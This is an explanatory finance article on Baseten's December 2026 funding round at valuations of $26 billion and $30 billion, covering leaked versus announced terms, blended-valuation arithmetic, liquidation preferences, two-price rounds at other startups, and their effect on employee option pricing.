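# Baseten's 2026 funding round at a valuation of up to $30 billion

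## The October report, the December announcement and the terms needed to read them

On 3 December 2026 Baseten, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses, announced that it had raised $3 billion from investors, part of it at a valuation of $26 billion and the rest at $30 billion. In June the company had sold shares at valuations of $11 billion and $13 billion. On 30 October Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, had reported a deal at the same two valuations as in December, but for about $2 billion.

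Tuhin Srivastava, the chief executive, founded Baseten in 2019 with Amir Haghighat, Phil Howes and Pankaj Gupta. The company sells inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce an answer each time somebody uses it. Blackbird's *Baseten* (2026), a note by an Australian venture firm that owns shares in the company, includes among its examples a doctor consulting Abridge and a programmer waiting for Cursor to supply code. Abridge and Cursor are separate businesses that use Baseten as customers. Stephanie Palazzolo and Katie Roof write in The Information's *AI Inference Provider Baseten in Talks to Raise $1 Billion at $11 Billion Valuation* that Baseten rents out Nvidia servers to application developers and helps them train, customise and run mostly open-source models. Most of these models are more precisely called open-weight, because their makers have published the trained parameters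 and anyone may run them, subject to the licence.

A startup raises money in rounds. In each round, it sells new shares to a group of investors on terms set in one negotiation. Rounds are lettered in order, and December's was the Series G. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually provides a large part of the money, while the other investors mostly accept those terms or don't invest. A tranche is one part of a round, with its own price.

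The $30 billion figure is a valuation, not the amount investors paid. A valuation is the price of one newly issued share multiplied by the total number of shares, so the sale of about a tenth of Baseten was enough to value the whole company. A pre-money valuation is the company's value at the agreed share price before the new money is added, and a post-money valuation includes that money. In the spring of 2026, Palazzolo and Roof wrote that Baseten was in talks to raise $1 billion at $11 billion, and specified that the $11 billion included the new money. It was therefore a post-money valuation, the pre-money valuation was $10 billion, and investors would have owned one eleventh of the company, or 9.1 percent. If $11 billion had been the pre-money valuation, the same $1 billion would have bought one twelfth, or 8.3 percent.

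Most coverage doesn't specify whether the $30 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. *AI推理基础设施火爆 Baseten半年估值涨至300亿* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 中财网, calls it post-money without giving a source. That is thin evidence, but post-money is the likelier reading because announced valuations normally include the new money. It also fits how Palazzolo and Roof's source spoke about the previous round. If the figure is pre-money, Baseten would be worth about $33 billion after the investment.

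Some investors paid more per share than others, which is why there are two figures, $26 billion and $30 billion. They can't be the pre-money and post-money valuations at a single price, because adding the $3 billion raised to $26 billion gives only $29 billion. The same is true of the June figures, since $11 billion plus $1.5 billion is $12.5 billion and the upper valuation was $13 billion. The press and the company tend to lead with the higher figure, called the headline valuation. The average price paid by all the investors implies a lower figure, called the blended valuation.

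### What changed between October and December

Baseten is a private company with no duty to publish a prospectus, so outsiders have to work out the terms of a deal from several sources. The company's own announcement ranks first because the company knows the terms and has to stand by what it publishes. Statements by named investors rank second, and press reports fill in the rest. The number of separate sources for a figure matters much more than the number of articles that repeat it.

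June's round shows why the order matters. Kaye (2026), in *AI startup Baseten hits $13 billion valuation*, named Sands Capital and Wellington Management as the leads. Baseten's press release that week listed Altimeter Capital, Conviction and Spark Capital as leads, and Sands and Wellington as co-leads. Blackbird's note gives the same three leads but lists Sands and Wellington only as participants. On a point like this, the company's list should take precedence, and Kaye's version looks like a shortened version of it.

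Rebecca Torrence and Bailey Lipschultz of Bloomberg reported on Friday 30 October, citing people familiar with the plans, that Baseten was set to raise about $2 billion in two tranches, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion, with Sands Capital to lead. Dina (2026) gave the same account two days later in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, warning that his outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. Between those two reports, Helena Ward published the same figures in EconoTimes' *Baseten Seeks $2 Billion in Funding at Valuations Up to $30 Billion* (2026). Ward credits people familiar with the plans and does not mention Bloomberg, but the wording and numbers are so close that it is safer to treat all three articles as coming from one source.

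The December accounts also share a source, Baseten's announcement, which is a better one than October's. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest version. Sands Capital and Altimeter Capital led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Sound Ventures, Greylock, General Atlantic, CapitalG, Spark Capital and Wellington Management. The item on 中财网 adds Battery Ventures. Baseten said it had raised more than $5 billion to date. Webrazzi's *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026), from the Turkish technology press, agrees on the amount, the lead investors and both valuations.

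The two valuations and Sands Capital's role were the same in the December announcement as in the October report. Altimeter joined as a second lead, and the round grew from about $2 billion to $3 billion.

If the $30 billion is a post-money figure, it includes the cash raised, so adding $1 billion to the round lowers the value of the existing shares. At the higher price, those shares were worth about $28 billion under October's plan and about $27 billion under December's. The price per share would have fallen by roughly 4 percent while the published valuation stayed the same. If the $30 billion is pre-money, the price per share did not fall. The difference is small beside the other uncertainties, but it means that an unchanged valuation does not necessarily imply an unchanged share price.

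Both lead investors already owned shares in Baseten. Sands Capital had co-led the June round, and Altimeter had joined the January round and led in June. Of the ten firms that Faisal and 中财网 name between them, only Sound Ventures and General Atlantic are missing from Baseten's published investor lists for its three previous rounds. An investor who leads a new round in a company it already partly owns has somewhat mixed incentives, because a higher price makes the new shares more expensive but makes its existing stake look more valuable. This is common and doesn't make the price wrong. But the price would be better supported if an investor with no earlier stake had negotiated it, and there is no sign that one did.

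### How far to trust unnamed sources

"People familiar with the plans" may be executives, existing shareholders, advisers, or investors who are still deciding. Several of these people gain from publication. For example, a report that a respected firm is about to lead at more than twice the last price could help a company with a half-filled round attract other investors. Such a report is best read as a description of a plan on one date by someone who probably has an interest in it.

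Baseten's own history allows a small test, because reporters obtained the terms of both 2026 tranched rounds early.

In the spring, about three months after the January round, Palazzolo and Roof reported a $1 billion round at an $11 billion valuation, citing a single person with knowledge of the fundraise. In June, Baseten announced $1.5 billion at valuations of $11 billion and $13 billion. The source was right that a round was coming and right about one of the valuations, but either did not know about the second tranche or spoke before it was planned. By 18 June, four days before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal had the larger sum and both valuations, according to *AI inference provider Baseten reportedly raising $1.5B in funding* (Deutscher, 2026). The October leak got both valuations and one of the two lead investors right, five weeks before the December announcement.

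The amount of money was the inaccurate part of both early leaks. In each case, the final round was one and a half times the size reported. Investors may have asked for more shares than Baseten had planned to sell, or the sources may have preferred a figure that the company was sure to beat. Nothing published shows which explanation is right. It seems reasonable to trust an early report about a Baseten round on the price and the lead investor, but to treat the amount as provisional.

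Two rounds are a small sample, and both closed. Leaks are dangerous when the deal later shrinks or collapses, and Baseten's record has no public example to show how such a leak would look. The $30 billion figure was correctly described as "reported" until 3 December, so the date of a November article matters.

### Two conflicts between the accounts

Faisal, writing after the announcement, says Bloomberg reported in October that Baseten was in talks to raise "between $2 billion and $3 billion", which would put the final sum at the top of the range. Ward and Dina both give $2 billion, with no range. They wrote within two days of Bloomberg's story, before the result was known, whereas Faisal knew the result and had a reason to make the two figures match. Faisal is also loose with numbers elsewhere, calling the increase from $13 billion to $30 billion roughly a doubling in one paragraph and more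 than a doubling in another. Bloomberg may have widened its estimate in a later story, but the figure to use for the 30 October report is about $2 billion, and the final round was well above that.

The other conflict is over whether the two tranches happen at different times. Ward calls the $26 billion tranche the first stage and the $30 billion one the "later installment". Webrazzi also describes two stages. Dina reports two tranches at two prices but doesn't give their order, and he defines a tranched round simply as one in which investors buy into the same company at two different prices. Faisal refers to one tranche and "a second", which could be a sequence or just a way of counting.

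If the $30 billion tranche came weeks after the lower-priced one, its buyers may have had newer information about the business, and part of the price gap could reflect progress made in between. If both tranches closed together, the gap reflects only who was allowed to buy at which price.

The evidence suggests one deal with two prices, though it doesn't rule out a short delay between the tranches. Both valuations were already in the plan on 30 October, so the higher one cannot have been a response to anything that happened in November. Baseten announced the whole $3 billion at once and seems to have counted all of it in its fundraising total. In January it put that total at $585 million, and adding $1.5 billion and $3 billion gives about $5.09 billion, which is consistent with the "more than $5 billion" reported in December. This doesn't prove that both tranches had closed, because a company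 can count money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

June's round is the nearest precedent. Baseten also announced both tranches together then, and Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some investors bought at $11 billion and others at $13 billion, so the split was between investors. The word "stage" may simply be a rewriter's or translator's choice for "tranche", which is French for "slice" and doesn't imply a sequence. Ward's version remains possible, but it rests on one short article with no named source, which is too little to support an argument.

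### What Baseten has not disclosed

The largest gap in what Baseten has published is how much of the $3 billion came in at each valuation. The $30 billion valuation could apply, for example, to only $300 million of the round or to $2.7 billion of it, and either would be consistent with everything the company has announced.

There is also no public account of the price each investor paid in the December round. The leads may have bought at a valuation of $26 billion and the later arrivals at $30 billion, but that is a guess. Even the amounts that individual investors put in are rarely disclosed. Blackbird called its June investment the largest it had ever made but, as Kaye noted, gave no amount. An exception is Nvidia's investment in the January round, which Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts at $150 million, half of the money raised. Nvidia also makes the chips in the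 servers that Baseten rents out, so it profits from Baseten's growth as a supplier as well as a shareholder.

The terms of the shares are the third unknown. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares held by founders and employees lack, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. Investors who pay different prices may also hold different rights, and strong enough rights can justify a share price that implies a higher valuation than the buyer thinks the company is worth. An American startup usually has to list the rights and original price of each class of preferred share in its certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state where it is registered. Anyone who needs the terms can order a copy of Baseten's certificate, which should show whether the two tranches are separate classes and at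 what prices.

### The funding history

The December round is Baseten's fourth in fifteen months. Fortune (2025) first reported the September 2025 round, and Baseten named the investors in its own post. The January terms come from the company's post on the Series E, and the June terms come from its press release.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series D | $150 million | $2.15 billion | Bond |
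| January 2026 | Series E | $300 million | $5 billion | IVP, CapitalG |
| June 2026 | Series F | $1.5 billion | $11 billion and $13 billion | Altimeter, Conviction, Spark (co-leads: Sands, Wellington) |
| December 2026 | Series G | $3 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | Sands, Altimeter |

Before these rounds, Baseten raised $75 million in February 2025, at a valuation of $825 million according to Sacra. Each later round more than doubled the previous valuation, using the higher price where a round had two. The intervals between rounds were about seven, four, five and five months. The December round accounts for about 59 percent of all the money Baseten has raised.

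The June row also shows how a second price can be left out. Baseten's press release gave both tranches, but the subheading of its post *Announcing our Series F* gives only the $13 billion valuation, which Dina and Faisal also use to measure the rise to December. On that basis, the December valuation of $30 billion is 2.3 times the June one. Using the lower price from each round, $11 billion and $26 billion, makes little difference, giving a ratio of 2.4. Mixing higher and lower prices changes the result more. The ratio is 2.7 from the lower June price to the higher December price, and exactly 2 from the higher June price to the lower December price.

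Over the longer period, the valuation rose about 14-fold, from $2.15 billion to $30 billion. Faisal gives "fifteen-fold", which matches a starting figure rounded down to $2 billion. The price of a share bought in September 2025 has risen less than 14-fold, because Baseten has since issued new shares in exchange for $4.8 billion from investors, so each older share is now a smaller part of the company. On the post-money reading, the $30 billion includes all of that cash.

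## Working out what investors paid when a round has two prices

The average price investors paid depends on how much of the $3 billion came in at each valuation. Baseten has not disclosed that split, but calculating the average for several assumed splits shows how far it can be from $30 billion.

The blended valuation is the average price per share multiplied by the number of shares after the round. This example assumes Baseten has 1,000 million shares before the round. The real number isn't public, but using 100 million instead would only make each price ten times higher, leaving every percentage and valuation the same. The count is "fully diluted", meaning that it treats all preferred shares as converted into common shares and includes employees' stock options, even those the company has set aside but not yet granted.

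The example also assumes that investors put $1.5 billion into each tranche, that both valuations are post-money, and that the $26 billion tranche closed before the $30 billion one. EconoTimes described Baseten's round in that order. *The Art of the Two-Step*, an article by a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the same order as typical, with the higher-priced tranche closing three to eight weeks after the lead investor's.

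### The calculation with the tranches in sequence

Subtracting the $1.5 billion of new cash from the $26 billion post-money valuation leaves $24.5 billion for the 1,000 million existing shares, or $24.50 each. At that price, $1.5 billion buys about 61.2 million new shares, bringing the total to about 1,061.2 million. Multiplying that total by $24.50 gives $26 billion, which confirms the price.

The calculation for the $30 billion tranche is the same but starts from the larger share count. Subtracting $1.5 billion from $30 billion leaves $28.5 billion, and dividing that by 1,061.2 million shares gives about $26.86 a share. The second $1.5 billion therefore buys about 55.9 million shares, which brings the total to about 1,117.1 million.

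The new investors have now paid $3 billion for about 117.1 million shares, or about 10.5 percent of the company. Their average price is $25.62 per share. Multiplying that by all 1,117.1 million shares gives a blended valuation of about $28.6 billion. Dividing the $3 billion by the 10.5 percent stake gives the same answer more quickly.

In this version, the buyers at $30 billion paid only 9.6 percent more per share than the buyers at $26 billion. The valuations differ by more, 15.4 percent, because $1.5 billion of the $4 billion difference is cash that the second group brought in.

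### The calculation with one share count

If both tranches closed together, it makes more sense to apply both valuations to the same final number of shares. Each group's stake is then the amount it invested divided by the valuation it paid. The buyers at $26 billion get 5.8 percent for their $1.5 billion, the buyers at $30 billion get 5.0 percent, and together they own about 10.8 percent. Dividing the total investment of $3 billion by that combined stake gives a blended valuation of about $27.9 billion. With 1,000 million existing shares, the two share prices are $23.20 and $26.77, which differ by the same 15.4 percent as the valuations.

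The result is lower because the $26 billion now includes all $3 billion of new cash instead of only half, which leaves less for the existing shares.

The blended valuation depends more on how the money was split between the two prices than on the method used to calculate it. If 80 percent of the money came in at the lower price, $2.4 billion bought 9.2 percent of the company and $0.6 billion bought 2.0 percent. Using the same share count for both prices, the blended valuation is then about $26.7 billion.

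| Share of the money at the lower price | Blended valuation, tranches in sequence | Blended valuation, one share count | New investors' stake, one share count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $29.6 billion | $29.1 billion | 10.3 percent |
| 50 percent | $28.6 billion | $27.9 billion | 10.8 percent |
| 80 percent | $27.2 billion | $26.7 billion | 11.2 percent |

None of these rows is an estimate of what happened. But whatever the split, the blended valuation must lie between $26 billion and $30 billion, and it can't equal $30 billion if anybody bought at the lower price. (If Baseten's figures are pre-money, the range becomes $29 billion to $33 billion, and an even split on one share count gives about $30.9 billion.)

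There is some reason to lean towards the lower half of the range. *The Illusion of the $1B Unicorn* (Lynch, 2026), an article for the share-trading platform EquityZen, describes rounds in which the lead investor commits a large part of the money at the lower valuation and a smaller part of the round is priced at the higher one. If Baseten followed that pattern, the 80 percent row is closer to the truth than the 20 percent row. However, Lynch is describing a type of deal rather than Baseten's round, and EquityZen has a commercial interest in arguing that investors should look to trading platforms for prices.

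Baseten's certificate of incorporation could narrow the range a good deal, because it should list the price of each class of share and the maximum number the company may issue. If the two tranches are separate classes, multiplying price by number gives the most each tranche could have raised. The actual amount may be a little lower, since companies often authorize more shares than they sell. The payments company Square, for instance, authorized 20.9 million Series D shares and issued 20.2 million.

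### Common errors

Confusing pre-money with post-money valuations distorts comparisons between rounds as well as the size of a stake. Part of the 2.3-fold rise in Baseten's headline valuation since June is the $3 billion of new money. A June investor's gain is the rise from June's post-money valuation to December's pre-money valuation. In the sequential example, the 1,000 million shares were worth $13.00 each at June's $13 billion valuation, and the highest December price was $26.86, about 2.1 times the June price. The multiple would be slightly lower if Baseten issued other shares in between.

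Another error is to take the simple average of $26 billion and $30 billion, which is $28 billion. This is nearly right if half the money came in at each price and both valuations use the same share count, but it is $1.3 billion too high if 80 percent of the money came in at the lower price. In that case, weighting each valuation by the money invested at it gives $26.8 billion, close to the correct $26.7 billion. The small difference remains because a dollar buys more shares at the lower price, so that price counts for slightly more in the correct average.

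The headline valuation is also much larger than the amount Baseten raised. All but $3 billion of it is a value placed on shares that Baseten did not sell in the round, and no investor offered to buy all of those shares at that price.

### Why even a single price does not give a market value

For most companies on a stock exchange, the share price multiplied by the number of shares is a reasonable measure of the equity's value, because the shares are all alike. A startup's shares usually differ, but the standard formula applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share, including common shares with weaker rights.

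The most important right here is priority in getting money back, which Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022) calls a liquidation preference.

Suppose a company has 900 million common shares, and an investor pays $100 million for 100 million new preferred shares at $1 each. The post-money valuation is $1 billion, which counts every share at $1 even though the preferred shares carry extra rights. The investor can either get the original $100 million back before the common shareholders receive anything, which is the most common kind of preference, or convert the preferred shares into common ones. If a buyer pays $2 billion for the company, the investor converts and takes a tenth of the price, $200 million. If a buyer pays only $400 million, converting would bring in $40 million, so the investor keeps the preference and takes $100 million. That leaves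 $300 million for the 900 million common shares, or 33 cents each. If the price is $100 million or less, the common shareholders get nothing.

If Baseten's preferred shares carry this ordinary preference and all rank equally, a sale for $15 billion, half the headline valuation, would still return the December investors' full $3 billion. Without the preference, their stake of roughly 10.8 percent would be worth about $1.6 billion.

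### Measuring the effect of preferred rights

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) estimates how much such rights inflate the announced valuations of 135 American unicorns, which are venture-backed private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Lawyers and law students read the companies' certificates of incorporation and coded the terms of each share class by hand.

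They then worked out what each class would receive at every possible final value of the company, whether it ended in a sale, a liquidation or an initial public offering (IPO). In the simplest case, an investor puts in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, and the company later sells for X. The investor receives the larger of the converted stake, (I/P) × X, and the preference, which is I, or all of X if X is smaller. An IPO often forces preferred shares to convert, which cancels the preference, although many contracts exempt investors from conversion when the IPO is small or its price is low.

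The final value is unknown, so the model treats it as random. It assumes the company's value has an annual volatility of 90 percent and the company is sold, fails or goes public after four years on average. Gornall and Strebulaev then solved for the present value of the whole company at which the newest shares would be worth what their buyers had paid. They call this the fair value.

Their basic example, which is close to the one above, is a company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion valuation after one earlier round, with 5 percent of its shares set aside for future options. Its fair value is $771 million, so the announced valuation is 30 percent too high. That excess rises to 94 percent if the newest investor gets twice the original investment back before the common shareholders are paid, or to 56 percent if the investor is instead guaranteed not to lose money in an IPO.

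In the final version of the study, from 2019, Gornall and Strebulaev found that announced valuations were on average 48 percent above fair value. Of the 135 companies, 14 had announced valuations more than twice the model's estimate of fair value, and 65 had an estimated fair value below $1 billion. The price of the newest preferred shares overstated the value of common shares by 56 percent on average.

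Square shows how these rights work. In October 2014 it sold preferred shares at $15.46 each, which gave a valuation of $6 billion when multiplied by 388 million shares. The model's estimate was $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, but the 2014 buyers had a guarantee of $18.56 a share, so they received $93 million of extra shares to make up the difference. In the later text of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev compare this protection to a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, which the unprotected shareholders pay for.

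A company's announced valuation can rise even as its value falls. In August 2008, after failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX raised money by promising the new investors twice their money back in a sale, before anyone else was paid. The announced valuation rose 36 percent from the previous round, while the model's estimate of the company's value fell 67 percent.

### How far the study can be trusted

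The model calculates "fair value" by assuming that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares and working out what that price implies for the other shares. It therefore can't show whether everybody in the round was too optimistic or too pessimistic about the business.

The size of the gap also depends on the assumptions. The median excess in the 2017 version was 37 percent, and changing one assumption at a time moved it to between 23 and 48 percent. The lowest figure comes from assuming that companies always choose between a sale and an IPO to suit common shareholders, which Gornall and Strebulaev call unrealistic.

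They also compared the model's estimates with what happened to the 44 companies that had since been sold, gone public or failed. The fifth with the worst results had been overvalued by 79 percent on average, and the fifth with the best results by 43 percent. Each group had fewer than ten companies, so this is only mild support for the model.

Gornall and Strebulaev make the most substantial qualification to their own study in *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (2021), which applied a revised model to 19,000 companies and allowed for the fact that startups keep raising money. Later rounds made little difference to the value of most shares. They considerably reduced the value of the strongest rights, such as a right to a multiple of the investment back or to be paid before other investors, because a later investor can negotiate to be paid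 first. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56 percent more than common shares on average. The original study, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, therefore probably exaggerates the effect of unusually generous terms, but its general finding holds up. The legal scholar Bartlett, cited in the law article *Time Enough for Counting*, also separately warns against valuing a whole company from its preferred shares.

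For Baseten, the model gives a sense of scale, not an estimate. Its December round was about a tenth of the headline valuation, the same proportion as in the basic illustration. An excess of 30 percent would reduce the $30 billion valuation to about $23 billion. Uber, whose latest investors had few special rights, had an excess of only 12 percent, which would reduce Baseten's valuation to about $27 billion. But when Gornall and Strebulaev modeled Uber as if those investors could block an IPO at a low price, the excess rose to 52 percent, which would reduce Baseten's valuation to about $20 billion.

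A two-price round raises a problem that did not arise in the study. If Baseten sold shares with identical rights on the same day at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion, the two prices cannot both have been fair, and the model cannot be used to choose between them.

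## Why startups sell shares at two prices and who bears the cost

A startup that sells similar shares at two valuations in one round gives some buyers a discount. Baseten did this in June 2026 and again in December. The people who negotiate the discount usually gain from it, mostly at the expense of later investors and employees, who may know only the higher valuation.

Founders who want a higher price can also wait a few months and raise again. Fortune's *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (2025) gives examples. Cursor, the coding company that uses Baseten, raised $900 million at a $10 billion valuation in June 2025 and $2.3 billion at $29.3 billion in November. The valuation of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, rose from $3 billion to $5 billion in two rounds within six months. In both cases the business had time to grow between rounds. A two-price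 round combines both sales in one announcement, and they happen weeks apart at most, so growth alone can't easily explain the difference in price.

### What each party wants

The lead investor wants a low average price. According to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI files not so confidentially to go public*, which draws on earlier reporting by TechCrunch, the lead usually puts most of its money in at the lower valuation and much less at the higher one. Eqvista's *AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices* describes such a deal at Aaru, a startup that models how customers and voters behave. The venture firm Redpoint could make most of its investment at a valuation of $450 million and invest more at $1 billion. With invented amounts of $40 million at the lower valuation and $10 million at the higher one, Redpoint's average entry valuation would be about $506 million, roughly half the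 $1 billion headline valuation.

The lead also gets a quick gain on paper. Venture funds report the value of their holdings to their own investors, normally starting from the latest sale price. Louis Lehot, writing for Foley & Lardner, gives the example of a lead that buys at $200 million a few weeks before other investors buy at $500 million. If the others invest $50 million and both figures are post-money, the lead's shares are then valued at 2.25 times what the lead paid, whether or not the business has changed. Lehot adds that accountants have raised problems with recording such gains immediately, since the holder can't readily turn them into cash.

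The main attraction for founders is the headline valuation, which helps with hiring and impresses customers. Lehot points out that a company valued at $150 million will struggle to recruit a head of engineering against a competitor that has just raised at $800 million. The second price does less to protect the founders' stakes. In the invented Aaru numbers, existing owners give up 9.9 percent of the company by raising $50 million at two prices, and would give up 11.1 percent by raising it all at $450 million. Using two prices lets them keep an extra 1.2 percent of the company and more than doubles the valuation they can announce.

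Later investors want a stake in the company. *When Everyone Wants In*, by two partners at the law firm Goodwin, reports that private funds held a record $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025, much of it in funds with limited time left to spend it. These funds are competing for stakes in a small number of companies. A fund that is too small or too little known to lead a round may have to pay the higher price or get no shares. It may also be reassured that a respected lead investor has examined the business, though this is less reassuring if the lead was only willing to pay half as much.

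The two-price structure therefore moves value from new investors who pay the higher price to those who pay the lower one. In the even-split example for Baseten's December round, the buyers at $30 billion received 5.0 percent of the company for their $1.5 billion. At the round's average price, the same money would have bought 5.4 percent. Existing shareholders also lose if the lead would have invested without a discount, because the company issued more shares than it needed to.

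### Discounts, merged rounds and responses to news

Journalists and lawyers call these deals "tranched", "dual-valuation" or "multitiered", but they use the same terms for deals that have two prices for different reasons. How well the higher price reflects a company's value depends on the reason.

Starcloud, which plans to put data centers in space, gave a discount to Benchmark, a prestigious lead investor. In March, the company announced that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation, with Benchmark and EQT as the leads. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, citing two sources familiar with the deal, reports that Benchmark alone had led a first tranche at a $250 million valuation. The second tranche closed days later and brought in many smaller investors. Starcloud disclosed the two tranches further down in its press release, but not the lower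 valuation. Defenders of such deals told Newcomer that some investors' money is worth more than others', particularly when a young company can use the investor's name.

Other companies merge two rounds into one. Goodwin describes first financings in which founders and investors negotiate a seed round and a Series A together and write the higher valuation for the later money into the original documents. That valuation is a forecast of how much the company's value should rise, or perhaps a concession to founders who have plenty of other offers. Because it is set in advance, it isn't evidence that the company has made progress.

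A real change in the business can also justify a second price. Lehot's examples are a partnership that opens up new distribution, a successful product release, and new commitments from large customers. It is normal to charge later investors more in these cases because the company's prospects are better than they were a few weeks earlier.

Baseten's December round looks most like a discount. Both valuations were in the plan by 30 October, so news from November can't explain the higher one. The merged rounds that Goodwin describes involve companies raising money for the first time. Baseten probably didn't offer the discount to attract a famous investor, since Sands Capital and Altimeter already owned shares. It may instead have been rewarding investors who committed large sums early. It is also possible that the extra $1 billion Baseten raised after the October report came from investors willing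 to pay the higher price, but Baseten hasn't said who paid which price.

### The size of the gap

Serval, which makes an AI-driven IT helpdesk, announced a $75 million Series B led by Sequoia at a $1 billion valuation. According to Eqvista, the lowest valuation at which Sequoia bought shares was $400 million. The table compares Serval's round with the other deals for which both valuations are known.

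| Company | Lower valuation | Higher valuation | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, December 2026 | $26 billion | $30 billion | 1.15 |
| Baseten, June 2026 | $11 billion | $13 billion | 1.18 |
| Aaru | $450 million | $1 billion | 2.2 |
| Serval | $400 million | $1 billion | 2.5 |
| Starcloud | $250 million | $1.1 billion | 4.4 |

The last column compares valuations, and the gap in price per share can be smaller. If both of Starcloud's valuations are post-money, the second group of investors paid 3.7 to 4.4 times as much per share as the first, depending on how much of the $170 million came in the second tranche.

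Two other well-known cases don't belong in the table. Gimlet Labs, a smaller inference company, raised $300 million at about $3 billion in a round that The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes as having three tranches. The valuation was 16 times the last one recorded by the data company PitchBook, implying an earlier figure of about $190 million. But that multiple measures the rise since a previous round, and the gap between the three tranches may be much smaller. The chip startup Etched negotiated its two prices separately. According to the newsletter The Cap Table, it closed a $300 million round led by Sequoia at $10.3 billion while in talks with the trading firm Jane Street about another at close to $20 billion. If that second round closed, a new lead investor would have agreed to the higher price independently, which is better evidence for that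 price than a second tranche in the same deal.

Baseten's gap is far narrower than the other three. Starcloud's headline valuation was more than four times the one at which Benchmark invested. In Baseten's December round, the two valuations differ by at most $4 billion, or 13 percent of the headline. Baseten's headline valuation rose from $13 billion to $30 billion in 164 days. At that average rate, it would take about four weeks to rise 15 percent, from the lower tranche's valuation to the higher one's.

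Baseten also disclosed both valuations, in June and again in December. The main complaints about two-price rounds are that the headline valuation bears little relation to what the lead investor paid and that the company hides the lower figure. Neither complaint applies to Baseten very much, although it is still unknown how the money was split between the two prices.

A narrow gap means that the two groups of buyers roughly agreed, but both prices could still be wrong, since both groups may have been too optimistic. The table is also a poor guide to what is typical, because reporters look for the most extreme cases. There may be many unreported rounds with gaps as small as Baseten's.

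### How common these rounds are

The only count of such deals comes from Carta, whose software keeps the share registers of many private companies. Lehot cites its figure of 20 deals "in just the past six to twelve months", with the pace picking up in the fourth quarter of 2025. The period is vague, and Carta normally has data only on companies that use its software. Any count also depends on how a single round is defined, and Etched's parallel negotiations might qualify under one definition but not another.

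Weston Moyer, managing partner of MVP Ventures, gave Newcomer a much higher estimate of about 25 percent of the deals he had seen in recent months. Six other early-stage investors gave similar answers. But investors see only the deals that reach them, and these seven may well be looking at the same small group of sought-after AI companies. If Carta's 20 deals were a quarter of the market, the whole market would have been only 80 deals, and American startups raise thousands of rounds a year. Both figures can be accurate if the practice is common among the most popular AI startups and rare elsewhere. This fits Goodwin's description of such terms as limited to "a narrow slice of the market".

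Bloomberg reported on 22 October 2026, eight days before its story on Baseten, that venture firms were using tranched rounds to push up the valuations of AI startups, according to Dina. This suggests the practice had not faded by autumn. None of these sources measures how common the practice is in rounds of a billion dollars or more. Moyer and the other investors work mainly with young companies, and Goodwin's examples are first financings. It is unknown whether Baseten's two consecutive two-price rounds are unusual for a company its size.

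### The dispute over disclosure

Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which supplies training data and expertise to AI developers, started a public argument about the practice on X. He wrote that he had seen half a dozen rounds in six months in which Sequoia invested in two tranches and "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". StrictlyVC also quotes him as saying that founders misrepresent the deal to their employees and then offer shares to angels, individuals who invest their own money. Foody called the tactic "deceptive", and Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that it was rare.

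Both men have a stake in the dispute. Mercor presumably competes for staff with startups that advertise these valuations, and Maguire was defending his own firm. Newcomer's reporting contradicts Maguire on how common such deals are across the industry, but it doesn't establish how many involved Sequoia. The deals could be deceptive even if they were rare.

A better defence is that the later investors agreed to the price. Most are professionals who could have asked what the lead paid. If they knew about the discount and bought anyway, it is hard to say the founders wronged them. People pay different prices for the same thing in many markets, and a lead investor often does work that benefits the others, such as checking the accounts and negotiating the terms.

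This defence depends on what the buyers knew. It applies to a fund that saw both prices in the documents, but not to an angel who heard only about the $1 billion round. Nor does it apply to employees, who take no part in the negotiation and often have no easy way to see its terms. Foody's criticism is strongest on this point. A startup can answer it by publishing both valuations and the amount raised at each, though this would give the founders a less impressive headline.

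Lehot accepts that the structure has legitimate uses but is wary of it, comparing it to selling the same house twice in one afternoon at very different prices. He writes that some institutional investors already refuse to take part. He also warns founders that investors in the next round will find the earlier terms and ask what changed between the two prices, and that if nothing did, the founders will have to explain why they advertised the higher one.

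### What happens to employees' options

Startups pay many employees partly in options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, so it pays off only if the share ends up worth more than that price. The options are normally for common shares, not the preferred shares that investors buy.

Section 409A of the US tax code penalizes employees whose options have an exercise price below the fair market value of a common share on the day of the grant. They owe income tax as the options vest (that is, as they earn the right to use them), plus an additional 20 percent tax and interest. Companies therefore pay an independent firm for a "409A appraisal" of their common shares. The tax authorities generally presume that the appraisal is reasonable for up to twelve months, unless something important happens. A new funding round usually counts, so Baseten would ordinarily need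 a new appraisal before granting options after December's round.

Appraisers often work backwards from the latest round to value the common shares, much as Gornall and Strebulaev did. They usually then discount that value because the holder can't easily sell. When a round has two prices, the appraiser has to choose one or decide how much weight to give each. Giving more weight to the higher price raises the exercise price of new employees' options, so they must pay more for their shares.

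In the earlier example with 1 billion existing shares, an even split and one share count, the two December prices were $23.20 and $26.77. If preferred shares are worth 56 percent more than common shares, the average that Gornall and Strebulaev found, the lower price implies an exercise price of about $14.87 and the higher one about $17.16. Somebody with 10,000 options would pay about $22,900 more to exercise them at the higher price. In a company with a gap like Aaru's, the exercise price could more than double.

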